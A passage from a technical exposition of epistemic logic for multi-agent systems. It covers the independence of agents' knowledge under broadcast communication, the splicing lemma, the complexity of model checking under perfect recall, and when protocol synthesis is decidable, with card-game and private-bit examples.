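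Let p stand for "it is raining", and suppose it is raining and neither sensor has detected anything. Agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 has detected rain, so M_1 K_2 p is true. Agent 2 considers it possible that agent 1 has detected sun, in which case agent 1 would know that p is false, so K_2 M_1 p is false. Catach's axiom therefore fails, although the three assumptions hold.

WD also does not imply the axiom of Fagin and colleagues if p can describe the agents' own states. Let Alice and Bob each hold a private bit, with all four combinations possible, and let p stand for "at least one of the bits is 0". Suppose Alice's bit is 1. If Bob's bit is 0, p is true and Bob knows it. If Bob's bit is 1, p is false, but Bob does not know this because Alice's bit might be 0. This hypercube with four states therefore allows the state of knowledge that cannot occur among robots reporting on the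 weather.

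## When independence survives communication

When two players have just drawn their hands from separate decks, their local states are independent, and S5WD_n describes what they know. Their local states could become linked once they act and observe each other, but Lomuscio and colleagues proved that this does not happen if the players communicate only by broadcast and remember everything they observe. At every stage of the game, any local state that fits the public record for one player can occur with any that fits it for the other. S5WD_n is therefore the logic of these systems at all times.

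### Homogeneous broadcast environments

A broadcast environment is *homogeneous* if the initial private states can occur in any combination. Formally, there is a set I_i ⊆ S_i of initial private states for each i from 0 to n, and the initial states of the environment are all the states

⟨ε, …, ε; p_0, …, p_n⟩ with p_i in I_i for every i.

At the start, no agent knows anything about another agent's private state or about p_0. The card game with two decks is homogeneous if p_0 is always x, but not if p_0 lists the undealt cards, because the hands then determine p_0.

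The theorem assumes synchronous perfect recall, and only traces consistent with all the agents' protocols count as possible. The notation r ~_i r′ means that agent i has the same local state after r and r′. The proof also uses this notation for agent 0, whose observation function is O_0, although the logic has no operator for agent 0's knowledge.

Every observation includes the latest external actions, so every local state includes the whole public record. Therefore, if an agent cannot distinguish two traces, the traces have the same public record and the same length.

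### Splicing two traces

The proof starts from the fact that if r ~_i r′, then agent i may perform the same actions after r as after r′. This holds for agents 1 to n because their protocols depend only on their local states. It holds for agent 0 because P_0 depends only on the latest external actions and p_0, which are the same at the end of both traces.

If two possible traces r and r′ have the same public record, *splicing* agent i from r′ into r means replacing agent i's private state at each time in r with its private state at the same time in r′.

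| Trace | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| r | Holds {1, 3}, plays 3 | Holds {2, 3}, plays 2 |
| r′ | Holds {2, 3}, plays 3 | Holds {1, 2}, plays 2 |
| r with player 1 from r′ | Holds {2, 3}, plays 3 | Holds {2, 3}, plays 2 |

According to the *splicing lemma*, the result is always a possible trace. Agent i cannot distinguish it from r′, and no other agent can distinguish it from r, because each agent's observation function includes only its own private state and the external actions, and the external actions are the same in all three traces.

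We now show by induction on its length that the spliced trace is possible. Its initial state is permitted because the environment is homogeneous. Suppose the spliced trace is possible up to time m. Let the next joint action be ⟨a_0·b_0, …, a_n·b_n⟩ in r and ⟨a_0·c_0, …, a_n·c_n⟩ in r′. The external parts are equal because the public records are equal. In the spliced trace, let agent i perform a_i·c_i and every other agent j perform a_j·b_j.

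1. The protocols permit this joint action. Agent i has the same local state as in r′, where it could perform a_i·c_i, and each other agent j has the same local state as in r, where it could perform a_j·b_j.
2. The joint action leads to the right state. Each agent's new private state depends only on its old private state, its internal action and the external actions. For agent i these are the same as in r′, and for the others they are the same as in r.

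The spliced trace is therefore also possible up to time m + 1.

### One product for each public record

Fix a public record, and let X_i be the set of local states that agent i can have with this record. Choose any l_0 from X_0, l_1 from X_1, and so on. Each l_i occurs at the end of some possible trace r_i with this record. Start with r_0, splice in agent 1 from r_1, then agent 2 from r_2, and continue up to agent n. The result is a possible trace after which every agent i has local state l_i. The traces with a given public record therefore form the product

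X_0 × X_1 × … × X_n.

If there are at least two agents, a two-step path links any two traces r and r′ with the same public record. Replacing agent 1's part of r with its part of r′ gives a trace that agent 2 cannot distinguish from r and agent 1 cannot distinguish from r′. No path links traces with different records, so the system consists of separate products, one for each record.

Lomuscio and colleagues call these products hypercubes, but by their own definition this is correct only if X_0 has a single element. Otherwise the products are full systems with several environment states. The same formulas are valid in both cases.

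A fact is therefore common knowledge exactly when it is true after every trace with the current public record. In a full system, one agent can know that another knows φ only if φ is common knowledge, so

K_1 K_2 φ → C φ

is valid, where C stands for common knowledge among all the agents. This rules out cases like the message with an uncertain delay, where the agents gained layer after layer of knowledge about each other's knowledge without ever reaching common knowledge. Gammie makes a similar point about simultaneous broadcast, which never makes the relation between the agents' states of knowledge more complex than it was at the start.

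### Soundness and completeness

S5WD_n is sound for these systems because each product is a full system, and a disjoint union of full systems is a weakly directed frame.

To prove completeness, suppose that φ is not a theorem of S5WD_n and that there are at least two agents. By the earlier completeness result, φ is false somewhere in a hypercube H under some valuation. We can construct an environment where agent i's private states are its local states in H, every combination of them is an initial state, and the only action is to do nothing. This environment is homogeneous. Its traces at time 0 form a copy of H, so φ is false after one of them.

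Since nothing changes in this environment, its traces at any later time form another copy of H. So for each time m, the theorems of S5WD_n are exactly the formulas valid at time m in all homogeneous broadcast systems.

Under the environment's valuation V, atomic propositions describe only the present state. Soundness does not depend on this restriction, so the theorems also hold when p describes the past, such as "player 1 started with cards 1 and 3". But the result covers only formulas about what agents know at one moment. Lomuscio and colleagues left open which axioms are needed if the language also includes temporal operators such as X.

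### Counting the traces of the card game

The small card game has nine initial states. If the players may play either of their cards, each initial state leads to four traces after one round, for a total of 36. Each player can play card 1, 2 or 3, so there are nine possible public records. Each card belongs to two possible hands, so each record leaves two possible hands for each player. The public records therefore divide the 36 traces into nine groups of four.

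Now suppose the protocol requires each player to play their lowest card. Each initial state then leads to only one trace, so there are nine traces after one round. A player with {1, 2} or {1, 3} plays card 1, and a player with {2, 3} plays card 2.

| Cards played | Player 1's possible initial hands | Player 2's possible initial hands | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 4 |
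| 1 and 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {2, 3} | 2 |
| 2 and 1 | {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | {2, 3} | {2, 3} | 1 |

Suppose both players hold {2, 3} and both play card 2. They observe the same things whether the protocol lets them play either card or requires them to play their lowest. If they were free to play either card, neither knows whether the other still has card 1 or card 3, even though both happened to play their lowest. If they had to play their lowest card, it is common knowledge that both still have card 3. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the protocol is common knowledge.

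The groups are products under both protocols because each player's choice depends only on that player's local state. A rule such as "play your lowest card unless the other player holds card 3" would link the two hands, but it is not a protocol, because players cannot see each other's hands.

The product structure also remains when players acquire new secrets during the game. Suppose each player can play either card and, in the same step, secretly swap the card they keep for the undealt card of their deck. Each player then has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible histories, so there are 144 traces after one round. Each of the nine public records leaves four possible local states per player, so the traces form nine groups of 4 × 4 = 16.

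### An announcement about two private bits

The theorem can fail if agent 0's announcements depend on the agents' private states. Suppose two agents each hold a private bit, and all four combinations are possible at the start. Agent 0 then truthfully announces that the bits are not both 1. The remaining combinations are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), with agent 1's bit listed first.

Suppose both bits are 0, and let p stand for "agent 1's bit is 0". Agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2's bit is 1. In that case agent 2 knows that agent 1's bit is 0, since the bits are not both 1, so M_1 K_2 p is true. But agent 2 considers it possible that agent 1's bit is 1, in which case agent 1 knows that p is false. So K_2 M_1 p is false, and Catach's axiom, M_1 K_2 p → K_2 M_1 p, fails.

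Splicing agent 1 from the trace with bits (1, 0) into the trace with bits (0, 1) would make both bits 1. Agent 0 would then have to answer yes, so the spliced trace, in which it answers no, is impossible. This is not a broadcast environment, because agent 0's permitted actions depend on bits it does not observe. If the modeller stored the correct answer in p_0 from the start, agent 0 could just read it out, but the environment would not be homogeneous, because p_0 would depend on the two bits.

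Independence survives when an agent announces its own bit. If agent 1 announces that its bit is 0, the remaining combinations, (0, 0) and (0, 1), still form a product.

### A private message over a lossy channel

Private messages can also link local states, as in the system without acknowledgements, where the sender is agent 1 and the receiver is agent 2. The table shows which of their local states can occur together.

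| | Agent 2 has nothing | Agent 2 has received 0 | Agent 2 has received 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's bit is 0** | possible | possible | impossible |
| **Agent 1's bit is 1** | possible | impossible | possible |

Suppose the bit is 0 and the channel has lost the message, and let p stand for "the bit is 0". Agent 1 considers it possible that the message arrived and that agent 2 knows p, so M_1 K_2 p is true. Agent 2 considers it possible that the bit is 1, in which case agent 1 would know that p is false. So K_2 M_1 p is false, and Catach's axiom fails again.

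The environment breaks the transition rule for broadcast environments, because agent 2's new private state depends on agent 1's bit. The second step of the induction therefore fails. Splicing agent 2's part of a trace where it received 1 into a trace where agent 1's bit is 0 does not give a possible trace.

If the channel never loses messages, Catach's axiom holds for the two agents, since the bit becomes common knowledge between them. If there is also a third agent, who knows that the message was sent but cannot read it, the axiom holds for every pair of agents, but WD fails. If the bit is 0, agent 3 considers it possible that agent 1 knows the bit is 0 and also possible that agent 2 knows it is 1, although no state makes both true.

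Fagin, Halpern and Vardi's axiom for robots that report on nature holds in the example with the lossy channel if the bit counts as the state of nature. Agent 1 always knows the bit, so pooling information never rules out a value that neither agent could rule out alone. Lomuscio and colleagues point out that the earlier result applies to systems with unreliable messages and unchanging facts, while theirs requires reliable broadcasts but lets the facts change over time.

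### Agents that forget or lose count

Even in a homogeneous broadcast environment, the axiom can fail if agents do not remember the public record. Suppose two agents start with blank private states and agent 0 broadcasts a random bit. In the same step, each agent privately either stores the bit or stays blank. In the next step, everyone publicly performs the null action, and the private states stay the same. This gives eight possible traces, since the bit has two values and each agent had two choices.

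If agents recall only their latest observation, each sees the null actions and its own private state, which is blank, 0 or 1. One agent cannot have stored 0 while the other has stored 1, because both heard the same bit.

Suppose the bit was 0 and both agents stayed blank. Let p stand for "agent 1 has not stored a 1". Agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 stored 0. Agent 2 would then know that the bit was 0 and that p is true, so M_1 K_2 p is true. Agent 2 also considers it possible that the bit was 1 and agent 1 stored it. Agent 1 would then know that p is false, so K_2 M_1 p is false. Adding a clock to the agents' local states does not change this, because the agents cannot tell from the time which bit agent 0 broadcast.

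With perfect recall, both agents remember that the bit was 0, so p is common knowledge and K_2 M_1 p is true. The eight traces form two groups of four, one for each value of the bit, and within each group each agent may have stored the bit or stayed blank. Without perfect recall, an agent may be unable to distinguish traces with different public records, and the splicing lemma does not apply to such traces.

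Independence can fail when agents remember the order of their observations but cannot count steps. Suppose agent 1 has a private lamp that is off at time 0 and on from time 1 onwards. Agent 2 has a private button that it may press at any step or never, and neither agent acts in public. With asynchronous perfect recall, agent 2 does not notice time passing until it presses the button.

At time 1, with the button still unpressed, agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 has pressed it. In that case agent 2 would know that at least one step has passed and that the lamp is on, so M_1 K_2 p is true, where p stands for "the lamp is on". But since agent 2 has not pressed the button, it considers it possible that the time is still 0, when agent 1 can see that the lamp is off, so K_2 M_1 p is false. With synchronous perfect recall, the time is common knowledge, and so is the fact that the lamp is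 on.

### Which games and puzzles fit

Battleships and Stratego are both homogeneous. In Battleships, each player secretly places ships on their own grid, and any arrangement by one player can occur with any arrangement by the other. A player then names a square, and the other replies "hit" or "miss". The shot and the reply are both public actions, and the reply depends only on the replying player's grid. Given the shots and replies so far, a player's own arrangement gives no information about where the other player's ships are.

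In Stratego, each player independently arranges pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent. The players move the pieces in full view, and when two pieces meet, each player reveals the rank of their own piece.

Bridge is a broadcast environment, but it is not homogeneous because all the hands come from one deck.

In the muddy children puzzle, some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. A parent announces that at least one child is muddy, and each child tries to work out whether they are. With three children, children 1 and 2 both see child 3's forehead, so their private states must agree about it. WD therefore fails before anyone speaks, just as it does when a third agent cannot read a message. Child 3 considers it possible that child 1 knows child 3 is muddy and also possible that child 2 knows child 3 is clean, but these cannot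 both be true.

With two children, each sees only the other's forehead, so all four combinations of private states are possible at first. The parent's announcement then rules out the one in which both are clean, which has the same effect as the announcement about the two bits.

### When the environment's state depends on the agents' states

The card game is not homogeneous if p_0 lists the undealt cards, but the players' hands are still independent of each other. Lomuscio and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem for such cases. It changes two of the assumptions:

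- The initial states only have to form a full system. Every combination of the agents' initial private states must occur with some p_0, but p_0 may depend on them.
- The external actions available to agent 0 may depend only on the latest joint external action. If the latest external actions are the same in states s and t, and agent 0 can perform a_0 with some internal action in s, it can also perform a_0 with some internal action in t.

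The preprint's formula for the second condition mistakenly has P_0(s) on both sides, where the second should be P_0(t).

This condition is stricter than the original one, which also lets agent 0's external actions depend on p_0. The two-bit example shows why the restriction is needed. If p_0 stores whether both bits are 1, the initial states form a full system, and agent 0 can announce the answer by looking only at p_0. That announcement would still link the two bits, and the stricter condition rules it out. In the card game, agent 0 does nothing, so the condition holds.

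Lomuscio and colleagues write that the splicing lemma still holds for agents 1 to n but needs rewording. Suppose player 1 holds {1, 3} in r and {2, 3} in r′. Splicing player 1 from r′ into r gives player 1 the hand {2, 3} but leaves p_0 as it was in r, with card 2 still in the deck, so the result is not an initial state. However, there is a possible trace with the same hands and the correct deck, and the players cannot distinguish it from the spliced one because they do not observe p_0.

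In general, one can choose a suitable initial p_0 and let agent 0's private state develop from it. The condition on external actions ensures that agent 0 can still make the same public moves. The traces with a given public record therefore form a full system, and S5WD_n is still sound. This system is not necessarily a product that includes agent 0's states.

### A machine-checked splicing lemma

Gammie proved a version of the splicing lemma in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and it is available in the Archive of Formal Proofs. Instead of homogeneity, it requires the spliced agent to have the same initial observation in both traces. The traces must also have the same common observations throughout, which include the public actions and a function of the environment's state.

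The extra condition replaces homogeneity at the start of the induction. If agent i begins with the same private state in r and r′, splicing agent i from r′ into r does not change the initial state of r, so the spliced trace starts in a permitted state. The later steps work much as before.

For example, suppose two players each draw one card from a single deck of a, b and c, and each may then secretly mark their card. In trace r, player 1 holds b and doesn't mark it, and player 2 holds c. In trace r′, player 1 holds b and marks it, and player 2 holds a. Splicing player 1 from r′ into r gives a possible trace, where player 1 has marked b and player 2 holds c. If player 1 held c in r′ instead, the lemma would not apply, and splicing would give both players c.

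This version therefore shows that the players' private choices are independent once the deal is fixed. It does not make the cards independent, so it does not imply WD, which already fails when the players draw their cards.

The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory SPRViewNonDetIndInit* adds the assumption that the initial states are a product of the possible private states and environment states, and drops the condition on the spliced agent's initial observation. The resulting lemma is close to the original, except that agents may share an observation of the environment's state, so anything one agent learns about the environment at the start, the others learn too. The table compares the four versions.

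| Version | Initial states | What the two traces must share |
|---|---|---|
| Lomuscio and colleagues, main theorem | Product of all private states, including p_0 | The public record |
| Lomuscio and colleagues, variant | Full system | The public record |
| Archive of Formal Proofs, general version | Any | The common observations and the spliced agent's initial observation |
| Archive of Formal Proofs, independent initial states | Product of private states and environment states | The common observations |

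Gammie (2026) stresses in *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* that the proof depends on the state recording the public actions and on all agents observing them. A secret ballot doesn't meet these conditions, because agents learn only the number of yes votes. Suppose each agent votes as it prefers. The announced total is one both in a trace where only agent 1 votes yes and in a trace where only agent 2 does. Splicing agent 2 from the second trace into the first would produce two yes votes with an announced total of one, which is impossible.

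## Model checking and protocol synthesis with broadcast communication

*Model checking* determines whether a formula is true in a given system, and *synthesis* finds protocols that would make a formula true. Both are difficult when agents have perfect recall, because even an environment with finitely many states then produces infinitely many local states. With broadcast communication, a finite summary of the past is enough to determine what every agent knows. Model checking then takes much less computation, and a synthesis problem that is undecidable in general becomes decidable.

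### The cost of nested knowledge

Model checking takes a finite environment, whose transitions already reflect the agents' protocols, and a formula built with K_i, X and U. The formula passes if it is true at time 0 of every run.

As in the security example with changing clearance levels, a program can track a single agent with synchronous perfect recall by storing the current state and a *knowledge set*, the set of states the agent considers possible. Cohen and Lomuscio explain in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* that the standard algorithms repeat this construction for each level of nested knowledge operators.

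In the example of the sender and receiver without acknowledgements, suppose the bit is 0 and has arrived, so the state is g2 and the receiver's knowledge set is {g2}. To evaluate K_S K_R p, the program must track which knowledge sets the receiver might have from the sender's point of view. The sender considers two pairs possible: g2 with the set {g2}, and g1 with the set {g1, g3}. K_R p is false for the second pair, so K_S K_R p is false. To evaluate K_R K_S K_R p, the program needs sets in which each state is paired with a set of such pairs.

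The number of these objects grows quickly with the number of states. With four states, there are 32 ways to pair a state with a set that contains it, and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) sets of such pairs. Most of these sets never occur in this small example, but in the worst case a program cannot avoid such growth.

Engelhardt and colleagues report the general bounds, which van der Meyden and Shilov proved in 1999. Without common knowledge, the problem is decidable, and the memory required is polynomial in f(k, m), where k is the nesting depth, m is proportional to the size of the environment, and

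f(0, m) = m and f(k + 1, m) = 2^f(k, m).

Each level of nesting thus adds an exponential to the complexity. With two or more agents, the complexity is *nonelementary*: no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it for all formulas. If formulas can also contain common knowledge, the problem is undecidable.

The exact complexity remained open for twenty years. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) showed that it depends on the *alternation depth*, which increases each time nested knowledge operators switch from one agent to another. For example, K_1 ¬K_1 p has alternation depth 1 and K_2 K_1 p has depth 2. For formulas of depth at most k, with k ≥ 1, the problem is complete for (k − 1)-EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory bounded by a tower of k − 1 exponentials, which is PSPACE when k = 1. The result holds for both synchronous and asynchronous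 perfect recall.

The table shows the cost for formulas with K_i, X and U under different assumptions.

| Agents and systems | Without common knowledge | With common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation, with or without a clock | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall, alternation depth at most k | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Synchronous perfect recall and no learning | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
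| Synchronous perfect recall in broadcast environments | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

An agent that remembers only the last few states belongs in the first row, because a modeller can store this memory in the state. Without learning, model checking with synchronous perfect recall takes little computation. It is still unknown whether model checking with common knowledge is decidable for asynchronous perfect recall without learning.

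Restricting the formulas can also reduce the complexity of model checking. Cohen and Lomuscio consider formulas that refer only to the present and the past. Such a formula is *positive* if it requires agents to know things but never requires them not to know something. They check a positive formula φ in time |S|^(2|φ|), where |S| is the number of states. For a fixed formula, this is polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested.

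Their program looks for a trace where φ is false. The negation of a positive formula contains M_i but not K_i. Given an automaton that accepts the traces where ψ is true, the program obtains one for M_i ψ by letting it also accept any possible trace that looks the same to agent i as one of those traces. This changes only the labels on the automaton's transitions. The program has to construct sets of states only when a negation applies to a formula containing M_i, and each such construction adds another exponential blowup.

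One example is a message that arrives either immediately or a second later. The formula expresses that once the receiver has had the message for n steps, "the receiver knows that the sender knows" holds when nested n times. The older algorithms take time of at least a tower of 2n exponentials, while the new one takes |S|^(6(n+1)).

### A finite structure for broadcast systems

Engelhardt and colleagues proved that, in broadcast environments, model checking with synchronous perfect recall is in PSPACE for all formulas with K_i, X, U and common knowledge, so the tower of exponentials does not arise. The problem is already PSPACE-hard for temporal formulas without knowledge operators, and is therefore PSPACE-complete.

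Their algorithm replaces each trace with a triple (s, f, t), where s is the initial state, t is the present state and f summarises the public history. For each initial state s′, f(s′) is the set of states the system could be in now if it had started in s′ and produced the same common observations. When the system moves from t to t′, the new function is

f′(s′) = {u′ : u → u′ for some u in f(s′), and O_c(u′) = O_c(t′)}.

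For example, suppose each player in the card game may play either of their cards, and player 1 plays card 3 while player 2 plays card 2. The table shows f after this move.

| Initial hands of players 1 and 2 | Hands they could have now |
|---|---|
| {1, 3} and {2, 3} | {1} and {3} |
| {1, 3} and {1, 2} | {1} and {1} |
| {2, 3} and {2, 3} | {2} and {3} |
| {2, 3} and {1, 2} | {2} and {1} |
| The other five combinations | None |

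Agent i cannot distinguish two triples if they have the same f and agent i observes the same thing in their initial states and the same thing in their present states. If player 1 started with {1, 3} and now holds card 1, player 1 considers the first two rows possible.

All agents have the same f, because they have all seen the same public events. The program therefore reuses the same table to find out what player 1 knows about player 2's knowledge, instead of constructing sets of sets. Common knowledge requires nothing extra either, since f stays the same along every chain of indistinguishable triples.

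An agent with perfect recall remembers all its private states. The triple contains only the first and the last, but this is enough in the environments of Lomuscio and colleagues. Let r be the actual trace, and let r′ be a trace with the same common observations in which agent i makes the same observations as in r at the start and at the end. Replacing agent i's private states in r′ with those from r gives a possible trace that agent i cannot distinguish from r. This trace starts and ends in the same states as r′, because agent i's private states are the same in r and r′ at those points.

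The argument fails if a private state can later affect a hidden part of the shared state, and the formal condition of Engelhardt and colleagues does not quite rule this out. Suppose an agent's private state is blank, heads or tails. From blank it can stay blank or change to heads or tails, and from heads or tails it always returns to blank. One step after heads or tails appears, a hidden part of the shared state copies it. An agent that has seen "blank, heads, blank" knows that the hidden part is now heads. But the triple contains only the two blanks, so the algorithm would wrongly conclude that the agent does not know this.

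There are exponentially many triples, but each takes only about |S|² bits, and the algorithm never stores them all. It looks for a run where the formula is false, which consists of a path to some triple followed by a loop from that triple back to itself. To determine whether a path of up to 2^N steps connects two triples, it guesses the midpoint and checks the two halves one after the other, using the same memory for both. It repeats this for each half until it reaches single steps, so it stores only about N midpoints at a time.

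The algorithm treats the outermost knowledge formulas as atomic propositions and guesses their truth values at each triple. To check a guess about K_i ψ, it recursively evaluates ψ at every triple that agent i cannot distinguish from the current one.

Independence reduces the information further. If the initial private states and the environment's initial states can occur in any combination, Gammie replaces f with a single set of states the system could be in now. In the card game, this is the set of four states in the right-hand column of the table. The program needs one bit per state instead of nine, since it no longer has to distinguish the nine initial states.

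### Large models and formulas about the past

Temporal formulas without knowledge operators are also PSPACE-complete to check, but this does not mean that knowledge operators cost nothing. In practice, formulas are short and models are large. For a fixed temporal formula, the time needed grows only linearly with the size of the model. Engelhardt and colleagues found a fixed formula with one knowledge operator for which model checking is PSPACE-hard as a function of the model's size:

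□(in → M_1 final).

They prove this using nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible states after reading the same word. Deciding whether such an automaton accepts every word is PSPACE-hard. In some runs of their environment, the system only generates letters, and "in" is true. In the others, the automaton reads letters, and "final" is true when it is in an accepting state. The agent sees only the letters, so after each word it cannot rule out any state the automaton could have reached. The formula is therefore true exactly when the automaton accepts every word. Since any system with a single agent can take the form of a broadcast system, the result applies to broadcast systems too.

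Formulas about the past can be harder still. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, study requirements such as

□(f → ◇_[0,D] K_a ◇⁻ f).

Here f means that a fault is occurring, ◇⁻ f means that f is true now or was true earlier, and ◇_[0,D] means "within D steps". The formula requires an observer a, who cannot see faults directly, to find out about every fault within D steps.

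Suppose the observer normally sees a steady light. If a fault has no visible effect, the observer never finds out. If the light goes out for one step when the fault occurs, the observer knows immediately and, with perfect recall, still knows after the light returns. If every fault eventually turns the light red but there is no limit on the delay, the observer always finds out, yet the formula is false for every D.

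Bollig and colleagues allow nested knowledge operators only if they refer to the same agent, so the alternation depth is at most 1. With only future operators and no time limits, this case is PSPACE-complete. With past operators it is EXPSPACE-complete, even with one agent, one knowledge operator and no time limits.

With past operators, a set of possible states is no longer enough, because two histories can end in the same state but differ in what happened earlier. The program also runs an automaton that tracks which past formulas are true, and it stores sets of pairs of a system state and an automaton state. The automaton can have exponentially many states, so a single set can take up exponential memory. Broadcast communication does not help, because the problem already arises with one agent. For a simple fact such as "a fault has occurred", a modeller can avoid the past operator by recording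 the fact in the state.

### Finding protocols

In synthesis, the agents' protocols are not given. Van der Meyden and Wilke call a formula *realizable* in an environment if some joint protocol makes it true at time 0 of every run consistent with that protocol. Each agent's protocol deterministically maps the agent's sequence of observations to an action.

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that realizability is undecidable in general with two or more agents, even for formulas without knowledge operators. Van der Meyden and Vardi proved that it is decidable with one agent, even for formulas about knowledge and time. They conjectured that it is also decidable for several agents in broadcast environments and in *hierarchical* ones, where the agents can be ordered so that each observes at least as much as the next. Van der Meyden and Wilke proved the conjecture for broadcast environments and disproved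 it for hierarchical ones.

For an example of a broadcast environment, suppose agent 1 holds a secret bit, and agents 1 and 2 both hold a copy of a random key, which is also a single bit. Agent 3 holds nothing. At each step, agent 1 can announce 0, announce 1 or stay silent, and the other agents do nothing. Let p stand for "the secret bit is 0", and let ◇φ mean that φ is true now or later. The specification is

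◇(K_2 p ∨ K_2 ¬p) ∧ □(¬K_3 p ∧ ¬K_3 ¬p).

Agent 2 must eventually learn the secret bit, and agent 3 must never learn it. This specification is realizable, although agent 1 cannot announce the bit itself because agent 3 would hear it. Agent 1 announces 0 if the bit and the key are equal and 1 if they differ, and then stays silent. Agent 2 can work out the bit from the announcement and the key, while agent 3 still considers both values possible.

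The shared key is essential. If the agents' private states were independent, agent 2 could learn the secret bit only if it became common knowledge.

### Reducing several agents to one

Van der Meyden and Wilke prove decidability by reducing the problem for n agents to a problem for one agent. They use their own definition of a broadcast environment, in which all agents observe a shared state in the same way and each agent's private state changes only through that agent's actions.

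The first step is to remove every private observation after the first. Because an agent's protocol is deterministic, its initial private state and the common observations determine all its later private states. An agent that sees its private state only at time 0 can therefore work out the later ones, so it knows just as much as before and can follow an equivalent protocol. The new environment E′ adds a bit to each state to record whether the state is initial. The specification is realizable in E′ exactly if it is realizable in the original environment E.

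The agents' information in E′ differs only in their initial private states. A new environment E^c has a single agent c, which sees only the common observations. Because c does not know the initial private states, it chooses a function α_i for each agent i that maps each possible initial private state of i to an action. The environment stores the actual initial state and applies α_i to agent i's part of it.

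In the example, agent 1 has four possible initial private states and three actions, so c can choose among 3^4 = 81 functions for agent 1. This one satisfies the specification:

| Secret bit | Key | Agent 1's first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Announce 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Announce 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Announce 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Announce 0 |

The specification still refers to the knowledge of agents 1 to n, so it needs translating. Let I_i be the set of agent i's possible initial private states, and let p_{i,x} mean that agent i started in private state x. The translation replaces each formula K_i ψ with

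⋀_{x ∈ I_i} (p_{i,x} → K_c(p_{i,x} → ψ^c)),

where ψ^c is the translation of ψ. Agent i knows everything that c knows, and also its own initial private state. If agent i started in x, it therefore knows ψ exactly if c knows that ψ is true on the assumption that agent i started in x.

Suppose the secret bit and the key are both 0, so agent 1 announces 0. Agent c then considers two cases possible: both are 0, or both are 1. In both cases, if the key is 0, the secret bit is 0, so agent c knows this conditional. The key is in fact 0, so the translation of K_2 p is true. Agent 3 has only one initial private state, so the translation of K_3 p is equivalent to K_c p. K_c p is false because c considers it possible that the secret bit is 1.

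The translated specification is realizable in E^c if and only if the original is realizable in E, so the existing procedure for one agent can decide whether the original is realizable. If the procedure finds a protocol for c, the original agents can follow it without further communication. All agents see the common observations, so each can work out which function c would choose for it and apply that function to its own initial private state.

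### Nondeterministic choices and private inputs

The reduction depends on deterministic protocols. If agent 2 could privately toss a coin during a run, its initial private state and the common observations would not determine the outcome of the toss, so removing later private observations would remove some of agent 2's knowledge. The translation of K_2 ψ would also be wrong, because it adds only agent 2's initial private state to what c knows.

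Van der Meyden and Wilke note that designers of secure systems often use random or otherwise nondeterministic choices to hide information, and they suggest extending the result to such protocols.

Independent private inputs make the problem undecidable again, even without knowledge operators. Suppose that at every step each agent receives a new input that the others cannot see. A designer can require all broadcasts to be trivial, so that the agents learn nothing from one another. They then act independently, which is the case Pnueli and Rosner proved undecidable. The single-agent reduction fails here because each agent's function would have to give an action for every possible sequence of inputs, and the number of these sequences grows without limit.

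### Hierarchical environments

An environment is hierarchical if its agents can be ordered so that each observes everything the agents below it observe, like people with security clearances who can read all documents at or below their own level. Van der Meyden and Wilke proved that synthesis in hierarchical environments is decidable for formulas without knowledge operators. With knowledge operators, synthesis is undecidable even for two agents, one of which observes the whole state and the other nothing.

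Agent B has synchronous perfect recall, so it knows the time, but it cannot distinguish any two runs at the same time. K_B φ therefore means that φ is true in every run at the present time, and M_B φ means that φ is true in at least one. Formulas about B's knowledge can relate different runs, which purely temporal formulas cannot do.

Van der Meyden and Wilke use this to simulate *lossy counter machines*, which have a finite number of control states and some counters. Such a machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 or test whether the counter is zero, but any counter can also lose value at any time. No program can decide in general whether such a machine can run forever from some starting value n while avoiding a forbidden state.

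The value of counter j is the number of different histories up to the present time that end in a state c_j. The simulation works as follows:

1. One history splits in two at every step. One branch keeps splitting and the other waits. After n steps, n histories are waiting.
2. Agent B starts the machine. Since B observes nothing, it starts the machine at the same time in every history, and the n waiting histories become the starting value of one counter.
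3. Agent A observes the whole state, so it can act differently in different histories. It reduces counter j by moving one or more histories out of c_j.
4. K_B ¬c_j is true exactly when counter j is zero, so the specification can require the machine to carry out its zero tests correctly.

The specification is therefore realizable if and only if the machine can run forever from some starting value without entering the forbidden state. Synthesis remains undecidable even if B's protocol is fixed and the formula does not mention A's knowledge.

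This is not a broadcast environment, because A keeps receiving private information during the run. Each time a history splits, A learns which branch was taken and B does not.

### Specifications that only require knowledge

Synthesis in hierarchical environments is decidable if the specification is positive, meaning that every K_i is within an even number of negations. The example specification is positive in its first half, which requires agent 2 to learn the bit, but not in its second half, which requires that agent 3 not learn it.

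Van der Meyden and Wilke remove the knowledge operators from a positive specification by having each agent i declare, along with each action, which of the specification's formulas of the form K_i ψ are true. The new specification replaces each knowledge formula with the corresponding declaration and requires ψ to be true whenever agent i declares K_i ψ.

If agent i declares K_i ψ at one point, it makes the same declaration at every point it cannot distinguish from that point, because its protocol depends only on its local state. The new specification requires ψ to be true at all of these points, so agent i knows ψ. The agent might fail to declare something it knows, but this does no harm, since a positive specification never requires an agent not to know something.

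This turns the problem into one about time alone, which is decidable in hierarchical environments. Van der Meyden and Wilke use it to decide a property closely related to deducibility on strategies, a notion from computer security. The table summarises when synthesis is decidable.

| Environments | Time only | Time and positive knowledge | Time and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
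| Broadcast | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Hierarchical | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
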